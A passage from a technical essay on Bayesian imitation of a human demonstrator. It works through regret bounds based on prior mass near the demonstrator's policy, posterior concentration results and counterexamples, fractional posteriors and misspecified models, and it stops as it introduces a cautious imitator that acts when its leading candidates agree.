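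Yang and Barron consider the worst demonstrator in a whole class. If N neighborhoods of radius ε cover the class, an imitator can put weight 1/N on the center of each one. Every demonstrator is then within ε of some center, so the regret is at most ln N + nε. Yang and Barron choose the radius at which the two terms are equal and prove that for many rich classes, such as a class of densities bounded above and away from zero, no estimator, Bayesian or not, can achieve a better worst-case rate of convergence. Their result is less informative about an individual human, who may be much easier to predict than the worst member of the class.

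All of these results except some of Martin and Hong's assume independent observations. A human's actions depend on what has already happened, so Sancetta's version of the neighborhood bound, which lets each outcome depend on all earlier ones, is closer to what imitation requires. Sancetta calls the bound well known and cites a 1998 survey by Barron. One example is a series in which each value is a multiple θ of the previous value plus random noise. When θ = 1, the series wanders without settling around any average. This case often needs special treatment in statistics, but the bound covers it unchanged, and the regret grows only logarithmically for common types of noise.

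### An example with a rate of 0.7

Suppose the demonstrator chooses between actions A and B and picks A with probability 0.7, regardless of history. The imitator's candidates are all the policies with a fixed probability q of picking A, and its prior is uniform over q between 0 and 1. The horizon is 1,000 steps. Because the prior is continuous, it gives q = 0.7 zero weight, so the exact-weight bound is infinite.

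For q near 0.7, the divergence per step is close to

KL(0.7 || q) ≈ (q − 0.7)² / (2 · 0.7 · 0.3) = (q − 0.7)² / 0.42.

A radius of 0.0005 nats, the best choice for this horizon, therefore allows q to differ from 0.7 by about 0.0145. The neighborhood runs from 0.685 to 0.714 and has a prior mass of 0.029. The negative logarithm of this mass is 3.54 nats, and the errors contribute 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.50 nats, so the neighborhood bound is 4.04 nats.

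The sharper form uses the prior average of exp(−1,000 · KL(0.7 || q)). Under the approximation above, this average is the area under a bell curve centered on 0.7. That area is √(0.42π / 1,000), or 0.0363, and its negative logarithm is 3.32 nats.

The true regret has a simple formula in this case. Under the uniform prior, the imitator considers every total number of A's from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, so each total has probability 1/1,001. Both the demonstrator and the imitator treat all sequences with the same total as equally likely, so only the totals affect the regret. The demonstrator's total has an entropy of 4.09 nats, and the regret is

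ln 1,001 − 4.09 = 6.91 − 4.09 = 2.82 nats.

| Quantity | Nats over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Exact-weight bound | infinite |
| Neighborhood bound, ε = 0.0005 | 4.04 |
| Sharper form | 3.32 |
| True regret | 2.82 |

The remaining half-nat gap between the sharper form and the true regret comes from Jensen's inequality. In any run, the share of A's usually differs a little from 0.7. The policy whose rate equals the observed share predicts that run better than the demonstrator's policy does, by half a nat on average, and the mixture benefits because it includes policies close to that one. The sharper form misses this because it uses each policy's average loss over all runs. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give formulas that show the same difference. In smooth families, the best guaranteed regret against the demonstrator's policy is half a nat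 per parameter lower than against the policy that fits the data best in hindsight.

According to another of their formulas, no predictor can guarantee an expected regret below about 3.2 nats over 1,000 steps for every possible rate. The uniform prior does slightly better when the rate is 0.7, but worse at the extremes. If the demonstrator always picks A, the uniform prior's regret is ln 1,001, or about 6.9 nats.

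The regret in the 0.7 example grows as half the logarithm of n, so a horizon ten times as long adds only 1.15 nats. In Haussler and Opper's family with a minimum reply time, the regret grows about twice as fast. The neighborhood there extends to only one side of the truth, and its width is proportional to the radius. In the 0.7 example, the width is proportional to the square root of the radius, so the neighborhood shrinks more slowly.

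Regret also adds up across parameters. Suppose the help-desk worker receives 1,000 requests of each of 1,000 types and escalates 70% of each type. If the imitator has independent uniform priors over her escalation rates, its total regret is 1,000 times that of the example, or about 2,800 nats, which is still only 0.0028 nats per request.

### Good predictions without any nearby policy

Neighborhood mass is sufficient for low regret, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the demonstrator flips a fair coin at each step to write 0 or 1. Each of the imitator's candidates is an infinite string of bits and predicts the next bit in its string with certainty. Drawing a candidate from the prior amounts to choosing every bit of the string independently and uniformly at random.

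After any history, the remaining candidates are the strings that begin with the bits so far. Half of their weight is on strings that continue with 0, and half is on strings that continue with 1. The imitator therefore always gives each bit a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right, so its regret is zero over any horizon.

Yet every candidate is infinitely far from the demonstrator, because at each step it gives probability zero to one of the two bits. Every KL neighborhood of finite radius is therefore empty, and both the neighborhood bound and the sharper form are infinite.

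The bound is loose here because of Jensen's inequality. If B is the set of all candidates, Prior(B) is 1 and the mixture M_B is identical to the coin. The inequality just before the Jensen step, regret ≤ −ln Prior(B) + KL(P_d || M_B), then correctly gives zero. The Jensen step replaces the mixture's divergence, which is zero, with the average divergence of its members, which is infinite.

Sancetta gives a weaker condition that avoids this problem. It requires a set of candidates with enough prior mass whose mixture predicts well, whether or not any single member does. Sancetta still uses KL neighborhoods in most of the paper, because the two conditions are almost equally hard to check in practice and some later theorems require the stronger one.

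Noise makes the divergences in the example finite, but the bound remains useless. With a noise level of 0.02, each candidate gives its predicted bit a probability of 0.99, and its divergence from the coin is 1.61 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the best neighborhood bound is about 1,610 nats, while the true regret is still zero. The sharper form gives about the same bound because all the candidates have the same divergence from the coin.

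An imitator can predict a human well even when it puts little prior mass near the human's policy. If its candidate policies are overconfident, their errors can cancel in the average, so that the mixture's uncertainty about the next action is close to the human's actual randomness.

The uniform prior over strings does much worse when the demonstrator follows one of the strings. The imitator still gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so its regret is 0.69 nats per step, or 693 nats over 1,000 steps. The neighborhood bound is exact here. The strings that match the demonstrator's first 1,000 bits have zero divergence over that horizon and a combined prior mass of 2^(−1,000), whose negative logarithm is also 693 nats.

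## How close must the nearby policies be for a given horizon?

The neighborhood bound holds for every radius, so we can choose the radius that minimizes it. A smaller radius excludes the less accurate policies, which lowers the bound's per-step term, but it also leaves less prior mass, which raises the one-time term. The per-step term matters more over a longer horizon, so the best radius shrinks. How fast the regret bound grows with the horizon depends on how quickly the prior mass falls as the radius shrinks.

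### Choosing the radius

Let C(ε) = −ln Prior(B_ε) be the prior cost of the KL neighborhood of radius ε. Over n steps,

regret ≤ min over ε of { C(ε) + nε }.

At the best radius, shrinking the radius slightly lowers the error term by as much as it raises the prior term. In the example with a rate of 0.7 and 1,000 steps, the best radius was 0.0005. Halving it lowers the error term by 0.25 nats but raises the prior term by 0.35 nats. Doubling it lowers the prior term by 0.35 nats but raises the error term by 0.50 nats.

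This calculation assumes that C(ε) stays the same as the horizon grows. That is true of every-history neighborhoods, and of average neighborhoods if the frequency of each kind of situation stays constant throughout.

A cruder rule is to pick the radius at which the bound's prior term and error term are equal. The resulting bound is at most twice the best one, because a smaller radius doesn't reduce the prior term and a larger radius increases the error term. In the 0.7 example, the two terms are equal at a radius of about 0.0027, and the bound is 5.4 nats instead of 4.0.

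*Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same balance for an agent that faces a series of related tasks. Its "prior-mass radius" is the smallest d that is at least as large as the negative log of the prior mass in the KL neighborhood of radius d. The agent turns what it learned on earlier tasks into a prior for the next one. If that prior puts more mass near the new task's true dynamics, both the radius and the paper's bound on the experience the agent needs get smaller. A designer could try to raise the mass near one human's policy in the same way, by first training the imitator on other people.

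Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, show that the trade-off between the two terms is not just an artifact of the proof when regret is averaged over demonstrators drawn from the prior. In place of the prior term, they use the minimum information an approximation must carry about the demonstrator's policy to keep its average divergence at or below ε per step. This information is never more than the average prior term. They prove that, for any ε, the average regret is at most the information plus nε, and at least the smaller of these two quantities. These bounds determine the average regret to within a factor of two.

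They also show that this average regret equals the information that the demonstrator's actions reveal about the policy. On average, a Bayesian imitator therefore incurs one nat of excess loss for each nat it learns about the policy. An individual demonstrator can still be much easier to predict than the average, as with the fair coin, which an imitator predicted perfectly without any nearby candidate.

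### When mass falls as a power of the radius

Suppose the prior mass within ε is c · ε^λ for some constants c and λ. The bound is then −ln c − λ ln ε + nε, and setting its derivative to zero gives

ε = λ/n, regret ≤ λ ln(n/λ) + λ − ln c.

The nearby policies' errors contribute a total of λ nats to the bound at any horizon, and the rest is the negative log of the prior mass on those policies. Making the horizon ten times as long adds 2.3λ nats.

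In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. The divergence grows with the square of the distance from the true parameters, so a radius of ε allows each parameter to be off by an amount proportional to √ε. The volume of the allowed region is then proportional to ε^(d/2). The 0.7 example has d = 1, so λ = 1/2 and the radius is 0.5/1,000, as found earlier. The help-desk example with a minimum reply time also has one parameter, but λ = 1 because the allowed error is proportional to ε rather than √ε.

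For the worker with 1,000 types of request and a rate of 70% for each, independent uniform priors give λ = 500. Over a million requests spread evenly across the types, the best radius is again 0.0005 and the bound is about 3,319 nats. The sharper form, which uses each policy's own divergence, gives 3,315 nats, so using a single radius loosens the bound by only about 4 nats, even with 1,000 parameters.

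### When mass falls exponentially

Some policies can't be described by a fixed number of parameters. A worker's escalation rate might vary gradually with how long the customer has waited, along a curve of any shape. A closer match then requires more numbers as well as more digits for each one, so the prior mass falls much faster. If C(ε) = A · ε^(−γ), the best radius and the bound are

ε = (γA/n)^(1/(1+γ)), regret ≤ (1 + 1/γ) · (γA)^(1/(1+γ)) · n^(γ/(1+γ)).

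For example, with A = 1 and γ = 1, the best radius is 1/√n and the bound is 2√n. Over a million steps, the bound is 2,000 nats, with 1,000 from the prior and 1,000 from the error. The bound per step goes to zero, but more slowly than in a model with a fixed number of parameters.

Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, bound the regret of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, relative to the best predictor in a class, on any sequence of outcomes. Their bound has the same form, with an error term proportional to the horizon n plus a term for the complexity of the class at a chosen scale. For predictors whose probabilities vary gradually with p features, the worst-case regret grows as n^(p/(p+1)). No method can improve on this rate, even if the outcomes are independent and follow one of the predictors.

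Ignoring constants, the regret over a million steps is about 1,000 nats with one feature and about 285,000 with ten. If the probabilities are smooth, with enough well-behaved derivatives, the exponent on the number of steps with ten features can fall to 1/2, the same as with one feature.

Part of the difficulty comes from probabilities near zero. An error of 0.01 adds 0.01 nats of loss when the demonstrator's true rate is zero, but only 0.0002 nats when it is near one half. For rates bounded away from 0 and 1, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, and the exponent improves from p/(p+1) to p/(p+2). This agrees with a theorem of Haussler and Opper for independent observations.

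The squared Hellinger distance puts both cases on one scale. It sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) use a related measure of complexity in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*. When the predictor also sees side information, such as the features of each request, their upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors for classes that aren't too rich.

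The number of policies needed to cover a class doesn't always determine the regret. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of linear predictors in infinitely many dimensions. Their general bound for this class grows as n^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, but a known algorithm achieves n^(1/2). Over a million steps, these rates give roughly 10,000 and 1,000 nats.

### When there is no mass within some distance

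A policy class small enough to run may contain no policy within some distance ε₀ of a human's. The bound C(ε) + nε is then usable only for radii ε of at least ε₀, so it grows linearly in n. The travel-agency class from the toy problem has such a gap when the agent's true rate for one feature is 0.7.

Linear growth is not always a problem over a short horizon. The table compares the best neighborhood bounds for three invented mass curves.

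| Prior mass within ε | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε^500 | 1,998 nats | 4,300 nats | 6,603 nats |
| e^(−1/ε) | 200 nats | 2,000 nats | 20,000 nats |
| e^(−10) for ε ≥ 0.01, zero below | 110 nats | 10,010 nats | 1,000,010 nats |

Each curve gives the lowest bound at one of the three horizons. A small class with a crude but easily found approximation has the lowest bound over 10,000 steps and by far the highest over 100 million. A designer therefore can't choose a prior from the growth rate alone.

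### When an exact description pays off

The same comparison applies to exact and approximate descriptions of one demonstrator. An exact policy has a prior cost of C_exact and no cost per step. An approximation costs less at first, C_approx, but adds ε nats per step. The exact policy gives the lower bound only when

n > (C_exact − C_approx) / ε.

For the worker whose 1,000 rates are 32-bit fractions near 0.8, the exact policy gives a bound of 22,200 nats. The policies that share the first seven bits of each rate give a bound of 4,850 nats plus up to 0.00019 nats per request, which is smaller for about the first 90 million requests.

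The approximation can also use more than seven bits per rate. Each extra bit adds 693 nats to the prior term of the bound and cuts the error to a quarter. At 90 million requests, the policies that share the first ten bits give a bound of about 7,200 nats, less than a third of the exact policy's. The exact policy gives a tighter bound than the best approximation for the horizon only after more than 10^21 requests.

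For a whole human, Christiano's guess implies a bound of about 7 × 10^13 nats using the exact policy. If the bound using an approximation started at 10^9 nats and grew by 5 × 10^(−7) nats per step (both figures are assumptions), the exact policy would give the tighter bound only after 1.4 × 10^20 steps. At one action per second, that is more than four trillion years.

### A class that no Bayesian mixture can combine

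A Bayesian imitator averages the candidates in its class, and sometimes a better predictor lies outside every such average. In smooth families, the resulting loss is small. Takeuchi and Barron show that when a family is not an exponential family, no prior confined to it achieves the best worst-case regret on individual sequences. The shortfall doesn't grow with the horizon, and putting a little prior weight on a slightly larger family removes it.

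Ryabko constructed a class in which the shortfall does grow linearly. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2. The class has one candidate for each sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s approaches, say, one third at a suitable rate. As long as the history matches its sequence, a candidate predicts 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. After the first mismatch, it always predicts 2 with certainty.

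If the demonstrator follows one of these sequences exactly, the candidate for that sequence loses about 0.64 nats per step, because it assigns probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 to actions that are certain. A coin predictor, which uses these probabilities whatever the history, loses the same amount. It isn't in the class, because every candidate in the class is tied to one sequence.

The mixture does worse. Its probability for the first n actions is the coin predictor's probability times the prior mass of the candidates whose sequences begin with those actions. There are roughly e^(0.64n) typical beginnings, so no prior can give most of them more than about e^(−0.64n) each. The mixture therefore loses 0.64 nats per step to the candidates' uncertainty and another 0.64 because the matching candidates have so little prior mass. On average over such demonstrators, it loses 1.27 nats per step in total,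 compared with 1.10 for guessing evenly among the three actions.

The neighborhood bound gives exactly this total. The candidates that match the demonstrator for n steps form a neighborhood with a radius of about 0.64, and the negative log of its prior mass is about 0.64n. Here, the prior mass within a fixed radius shrinks as the horizon grows.

Ryabko's predictor with sublinear regret averages the coin predictor, a uniform guess and a mixture that handles sequences ending in all 2s. The theorem needs several conditions:

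- The class is uncountable. With a countable class, a mixture can give every candidate positive weight, so the exact-weight bound applies.
- The prior puts all its weight on the class.
- The demonstrator can be any process and need not belong to the class.
- Regret means expected log loss relative to the best candidate for that demonstrator, averaged per step over an infinite horizon.

The last condition differs from the regret used so far, which is measured relative to the demonstrator. By that measure, even the best candidate in Ryabko's class has linear regret.

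A class stored on a computer is finite, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that may not help over a realistic horizon. If the class had one candidate for every typical beginning of 1,000 steps, the extra loss over those steps would still be about 640 nats. Adding the coin predictor to the class with a prior weight of 1% would work better, limiting the extra loss to 4.6 nats. But the designer has to think of adding it, and Ryabko leaves open which classes need a predictor from outside the class.

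The result changes if the demonstrator does belong to the class. Ryabko proved in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) that, for any class, some mixture of countably many members then achieves the best possible worst-case loss per step in the long run. He gave a finite-horizon version in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018). For any predictor, there is a prior on countably many members whose mixture has a loss over n steps that is higher by at most 8 ln n nats plus smaller terms, whichever member is the demonstrator. Over a million steps, 8 ln n is about 110 nats.

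This prior covers only countably many members of a class that may be uncountable, so it may give the demonstrator's policy zero weight. The proof shows that a suitable prior exists, but Ryabko knows of no general method for finding one. Ryabko advises choosing a class large enough to contain the source of the data, even if this raises the worst-case loss. For a human demonstrator, following that advice again requires a class too large for any computer to handle.

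### Many separate episodes

So far, the horizon has been one long run. Many imitators instead learn from N separate episodes of H steps each, such as N work shifts or N documents, and then have to do well on a new one. If the episodes are independent and each starts with an empty history, a policy within ε per step has a divergence of at most Hε per episode. The neighborhood bound for all the episodes together is

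regret ≤ −ln Prior(B_ε) + NHε.

By the chain rule, this regret is the sum of N terms. The first is the expected divergence on an episode before any training, the next is the divergence after one training episode, and so on up to N − 1. Dividing by N gives the expected divergence on a fresh episode, averaged over when training stops:

average divergence per episode ≤ −ln Prior(B_ε)/N + Hε.

Within the fresh episode, the imitator keeps updating its weights as it watches the demonstrator. Averaging over stopping times is necessary because the errors may be concentrated anywhere in training, including near the end. Haussler and Opper describe how to get a single predictor with the same guarantee by averaging the predictions of the N partly trained imitators. By Jensen's inequality, the divergence of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the individual divergences.

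More training episodes reduce only the prior-mass term of the bound, not Hε, so the radius ε must be well below 1/H for the bound to become small. With a radius of 1/H, the bound is at least 1 nat per episode, however many episodes the imitator sees.

This example assumes a negative log prior mass of 10^9 nats, episodes of 10^4 steps, and a target of 0.01 nats per episode, split equally between the error term and the prior term. The error term allows a radius of at most 0.005/10^4 = 5 × 10^(−7). The prior term requires at least 10^9/0.005 = 2 × 10^11 episodes, which is 2 × 10^15 actions, or about 63 million years at one action per second.

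A target of 0.01 nats per step in one long run would be far easier to meet. With the same prior mass and an equal split, the radius could be 0.005 and the run would need 2 × 10^11 steps, 10,000 times fewer. The larger neighborhood would probably have more prior mass, which would reduce the number of steps further.

The mass curve determines how the required number of episodes grows with their length. If the mass is ε^500 and the target is the same 0.01 nats, the imitator needs about 900,000 episodes of 10,000 steps, and only about a million if the episodes are ten times as long. If the mass is e^(−1/ε), it needs 400 million episodes of 10,000 steps, and ten times as many if they are ten times as long. If there is no mass within 0.01 of the demonstrator, the bound for 10,000-step episodes never falls below 100 nats per episode.

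Episode length doesn't matter if the demonstrator's exact policy has positive weight, because the radius can then be zero. With equal weights on the 531,441 candidates in the travel-agency problem, about 1,300 episodes of any length are enough for 0.01 nats. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for an imitator that selects the single policy with the highest likelihood. If the demonstrator is one of M candidates, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole episodes is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/N, with probability at least 1 − δ.

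Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the demonstrator is not in the class. Even if the best policy in the class is very close to the demonstrator in squared Hellinger distance over a whole episode, choosing a policy by log loss can give a distance about H times as large. They prove that no method that chooses a policy from the class by minimizing a sum of per-step losses can avoid a factor of this order in general. Their proof uses a case where the best policy's squared distance is only 2^(−H), and they leave open whether the factor is also unavoidable at larger distances. Another estimator reduces the factor to a constant but is impractical to compute for large classes.

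The neighborhood bound has no such extra factor because it requires closeness in KL divergence, which is a stricter condition. Suppose one shift in 1,000 has a system outage, and a candidate matches the worker perfectly on all other shifts but loses 1 nat at each of the 10,000 steps of an outage shift. Its squared Hellinger distance from her is at most 0.002. Its KL divergence is 10 nats per episode, or 0.001 per step, which is 2,000 times the radius in the example above. Log loss heavily penalizes this candidate for its rare bad shifts, so the imitator may prefer one that is slightly wrong every day.

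## What changes if the imitator relies on its posterior?

The neighborhood bound limits the mixture's prediction errors, but not how much posterior weight ends up on policies far from the demonstrator's. A mixture of such policies can still predict well.

This makes no difference to an imitator that draws a new candidate from the posterior before each action, because it takes each action with exactly the probability the mixture assigns it. But it matters for an imitator that acts on its most probable candidate, or that acts only when its leading candidates agree, and for an engineer who inspects a leading candidate to learn how the demonstrator behaves.

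Even a large prior weight on the demonstrator's exact policy doesn't guarantee that the posterior concentrates near it. In the earlier example of a demonstrator who flips a fair coin, the candidates were infinite strings of bits. Suppose the imitator instead gives half its prior weight to the coin policy and spreads the other half over the strings. The mixture of strings makes the same predictions as the coin policy, so the coin policy keeps a posterior weight of one half forever. The other half stays on candidates that are certain about the next bit and wrong about half the time.

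### Schwartz's theorem

Most of the theory about posteriors concerns independent observations. Suppose the imitator watches only how long the demonstrator takes to reply, and each candidate is a probability density for the reply time. If the prior puts positive mass on every KL neighborhood of the true density, however small, then by Schwartz's theorem the posterior weight on every weak neighborhood of that density goes to 1 with probability one. A weak neighborhood contains the candidates that give nearly the right averages for a finite list of bounded, continuous functions of the reply time. In practice, such a candidate is nearly right about how often a reply comes within 20 seconds, or within 40.

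We can see why the theorem holds by writing the posterior weight of a set of candidates as a fraction. The denominator sums every candidate's prior weight times its likelihood ratio, which is the density the candidate gave to the data divided by the true density. The numerator is the same sum over only the candidates in the set. Under Schwartz's condition, the denominator can't shrink exponentially, so for any c > 0 it eventually stays above e^(−cn).

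Each new observation multiplies the numerator by the density that the set's mixture gave to it, divided by the true density. *New Approaches to Bayesian Consistency* (Walker, 2004) uses this to show that a set loses all of its posterior weight if its mixture stays at least some fixed Hellinger distance from the truth. For example, if every candidate in a set overstates the share of replies within 20 seconds by at least 0.01, their mixture does too, so it can't approach the truth. The candidates outside a weak neighborhood of the truth fall into finitely many groups of this kind, so they all lose their weight.

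Candidates that are far from the truth in Hellinger distance don't always fall into such groups, because their errors can cancel. (The problem doesn't arise if the demonstrator just escalates a fixed share of requests, since a candidate with nearly the right rate is also close in Hellinger distance.)

### Barron's counterexample

In 1988, Andrew Barron constructed a prior that satisfies Schwartz's condition but whose posterior repeatedly puts nearly all its weight far from the truth. Barron and colleagues work through the example in full. In a help-desk version, the demonstrator's reply time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 minute, so the true density is uniform.

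Half of the prior is on a family of smooth densities with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of each from the uniform density is exactly θ nats, and the prior density of θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ). Every KL neighborhood of the truth therefore has positive prior mass, but the mass within ε nats falls roughly as e^(−1/ε) as ε shrinks.

The other half of the prior is on rough densities, arranged in levels N = 1, 2, 3, …. Level N divides the minute into 2N² equal intervals, and each of its densities equals 2 on half of the intervals and 0 on the rest. Level 2, for example, has eight intervals and 70 densities. The prior weight of level N is proportional to 1/N² and is split equally among its densities. Every rough density assigns zero probability to half of all reply times, and its squared Hellinger distance from the uniform density is 0.59, where the maximum possible is 2.

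After n replies, a rough density that is positive on all of them has a likelihood ratio of 2^n, and any other rough density has a ratio of zero. At levels well above n, roughly one density in 2^n is positive on all the replies, so the two factors cancel. The rough half's total therefore shrinks only about as fast as 1/n.

The smooth half's total shrinks much faster. The smooth densities all favor longer replies, so whenever the replies so far have been short on balance, the total is at most a constant times e^(−2√n). With probability one, the replies are short on balance infinitely often, and the rough densities' share of the posterior weight gets arbitrarily close to 1. After 100 replies, there is an even chance that the smooth half has less than a hundred-thousandth of the posterior weight.

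The mixture predicts well throughout. The average of all the densities at any one level is exactly uniform, and the rough half alone limits the mixture's excess loss over 100 replies to about 6 nats. The sharper form of the neighborhood bound gives a limit of about 22 nats, because the rough densities all have infinite KL divergence from the truth and so contribute nothing to it. The posterior weight moves to the rough half because those densities, taken together, have predicted better than the smooth ones.

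### How likely is such a failure?

*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, from October 2025, describes Barron's example as the only known case in which the posterior is inconsistent in Hellinger distance even though Schwartz's condition holds. With the same prior, the posterior concentrates around the true density if it is any density in the class other than the uniform one.

The paper also proves a more general result, for classes in which a candidate's likelihood ratio can grow by at most a constant factor per observation. The posterior can fail only if it keeps returning to candidates whose likelihood ratio is about e^(γn), for some γ > 0. The prior mass of those candidates must then be about e^(−γn). In Barron's example, the likelihood ratio is 2^n and the prior mass is about 2^(−n), so γ is ln 2. The paper concludes that the failure is no practical concern, because a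 statistician would have to know the true density to build such a prior.

That is less reassuring for a human's policy than for density estimation. The rough half of Barron's prior is close to an ordinary description-length prior. Naming the level takes about 2 log₂ N bits, naming one density within it takes about 2N² more, and each density's weight shrinks accordingly. A description-length prior normally avoids the problem because the uniform density also has a short description, but a human's policy does not have one. With a short description, the uniform density itself has positive weight, and the rough half's total, which shrinks as 1/n, eventually falls far below that weight.

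However, the bad candidates must still average out to the demonstrator's policy, and matching a human's policy by accident is much harder than matching a purely random one. If the demonstrator in the coin example chose 0 with probability 0.7, the strings would fall behind her exact policy by 0.08 nats per step and soon lose their weight.

### Limits on complex candidates

Barron and colleagues rule out the failure with a second condition. For each n, it must be possible to divide the class into a main part and a remainder whose prior mass is exponentially small in n. The main part must have a list of at most e^(cn) upper brackets, which are functions that integrate to barely more than 1, such that every density in the main part lies below one of them. For the posterior to concentrate within a Hellinger distance r of the truth, c = r²/5 is small enough when the brackets integrate to at most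 1 + r²/16. Any one bracket far from the truth has an exponentially small chance of fitting the data well, and the list is short enough that none of them is likely to.

Barron's prior does not meet this condition. Level N has about e^(1.4N²) densities, so a list of e^(cn) densities covers only the levels up to some multiple of √n. The higher levels together have prior mass of order 1/√n, which is not exponentially small. The condition would hold if the weight of level N fell as e^(−N²) instead of 1/N².

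Walker gives an alternative that is often easier to check. It requires that the candidates far from the truth can be covered with small Hellinger balls so that the square roots of the balls' prior masses have a finite sum. Schwartz's condition is then enough for the posterior to concentrate in Hellinger distance. Barron's prior fails this requirement because the square root of level N's mass is proportional to 1/N, and the sum of 1/N over all levels is infinite.

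A theorem that Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart published in 2000 also says how fast the posterior concentrates. Martin and Hong restate it. With ε as the KL radius, which shrinks as n grows, it has three conditions:

- **Prior mass.** The candidates whose KL divergence and expected squared log ratio are both at most ε have a prior mass of at least e^(−Cnε).
- **Sieve.** A chosen part of the class, called the sieve, leaves out a prior mass of at most about e^(−rnε), where r is greater than C + 1.
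- **Entropy.** The logarithm of the number of Hellinger balls of radius √ε needed to cover the sieve is at most a constant times nε.

Under these conditions, the posterior weight on candidates farther than some constant times √ε from the demonstrator in Hellinger distance goes to zero. The prior-mass condition keeps the denominator of the posterior above roughly e^(−(C+1)nε) with high probability, and the sieve condition makes the prior mass of the omitted candidates negligible by comparison. The entropy condition limits the number of chances for a bad candidate to fit the data by luck.

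The sieve and entropy conditions, which the neighborhood bound doesn't need, can conflict with the need for prior mass near a human demonstrator's policy. That policy is complex, so a prior that sharply reduces the weight of complex candidates may also reduce the mass near it.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

There is a way to get a concentrated posterior from prior mass alone. A fractional posterior raises each candidate's likelihood to a power η below 1 before multiplying it by the prior weight:

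w_η(π | data) ∝ w(π) · P_π(data)^η.

Ordinary Bayes has η = 1, and a smaller η makes the weights respond more slowly to the data.

Setting η = 1/2 works because it replaces each candidate's likelihood ratio with its square root, which shrinks on average for a bad candidate. Under the true distribution, the expected ratio itself can stay at 1 forever, however bad the candidate is. With each reply, the ratio of one of Barron's rough densities either doubles or drops to zero, with equal probability, so its average never changes. The square root is either multiplied by 1.41 or drops to zero, so its average is multiplied by 0.71 with each reply. After 100 replies, the rough half's total is therefore about 2^(−50), or e^(−35), while the smooth half's is typically around e^(−14), so the smooth half keeps nearly all of the weight. The number of rough densities doesn't matter, because the average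 shrinks equally fast for each of them, and the class can be arbitrarily complex.

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, make this precise for independent observations. For η = 1/2 and any radius ε, their results give

expected squared Hellinger distance ≤ ε + (2/n) · (−ln Prior(B_ε)),

where the expectation is over both the data and a candidate drawn from the fractional posterior. The right-hand side has the same ingredients as the neighborhood bound divided by n, but the prior term counts double. In the example with a rate of 0.7 and 1,000 steps, the best radius gives 0.0074, which corresponds to an error of about 0.08 in the rate.

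The theorem requires the true distribution to be in the class, but not to have any prior weight. We can therefore add the demonstrator's policy to any class and give it zero weight, which leaves the posterior unchanged, and the bound applies. The bound can't fall below the divergence of the nearest candidates that have weight. If that divergence is tiny, the fractional posterior is mostly on policies close to the demonstrator's. If it is large, the bound doesn't show that the posterior favors the best candidates available.

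### When every candidate is wrong

A posterior can put nearly all its weight on one candidate even when no candidate is good. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example with two candidates, which choose action A with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The demonstrator chooses A half of the time, so the two are equally wrong. But each A multiplies the likelihood of the 0.8 candidate relative to the other by four, and each B divides it by four. After 10,000 steps, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that one candidate has at least 2^200 times the weight of the other.

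Their main example is a regression problem. Half of the data points have random inputs and outputs that scatter around zero, and the other half are exactly at (0, 0). The candidates are curves or linear functions of many inputs, each with a constant noise level. The best candidate is the flat line at zero, with half the noise variance of the scattered points. The prior gave substantial weight to the simple models that contain this candidate, but the posterior moved to models with many inputs and wrong predictions. In a version with up to 50 inputs, the average squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best candidate.

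Over the same stretch, the mixture did very well on log loss, and by about the 90th point its total was more than 30 nats below the best single candidate's. The mixture was very confident at zero, where half of the data lay, and gained more there than it lost elsewhere. No accurate candidate could do this, because each has the same noise level everywhere. If one of the candidates had generated the data, and the prior had been right about how likely each was, the mixture would have had at most an e^(−30) chance of beating that candidate by 30 nats. Such a gap is therefore strong evidence that the class or the prior is wrong.

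In this regression, the posterior recovered after about 100 points. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that the posterior never recovers in a classification problem with infinitely many dimensions. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, most of the weight stays on bad candidates forever, although the particular candidates keep changing.

This kind of failure requires a mixture that differs substantially from every candidate, so it can't occur in a class that contains all mixtures of its members. For other classes, a smaller η helps, but a value just below 1 may not be small enough. Grünwald and Mehta assume there is a power η̄ such that, for every other candidate, the ratio of its likelihood to the best candidate's, raised to η̄, has an expected value of at most 1. Their bound then holds for any η below η̄. If the class contains the truth, η̄ can be 1. If the data are Gaussian and every candidate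 assumes the wrong variance, η̄ is the assumed variance divided by the true one, so assuming a quarter of the true variance requires an η below 1/4.

The engineer doesn't know the true variance, so she must choose η from the data. Learning η by Bayesian methods worked badly in the regression experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen instead choose the η for which candidates drawn from the posterior, rather than their mixture, have predicted best so far. In a version of the regression with polynomial curves, this gave an η of about 0.4 and accurate predictions. For an imitator whose only job is to predict with low log loss, they recommend the ordinary posterior.

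### Acting only when the leading candidates agree

Cohen and colleagues' imitator depends on its posterior more than a plain mixture does. At each step, it ranks the candidates by posterior weight and forms a top set. With α as the caution setting, a candidate joins this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it. The set therefore has at most 1/α members.

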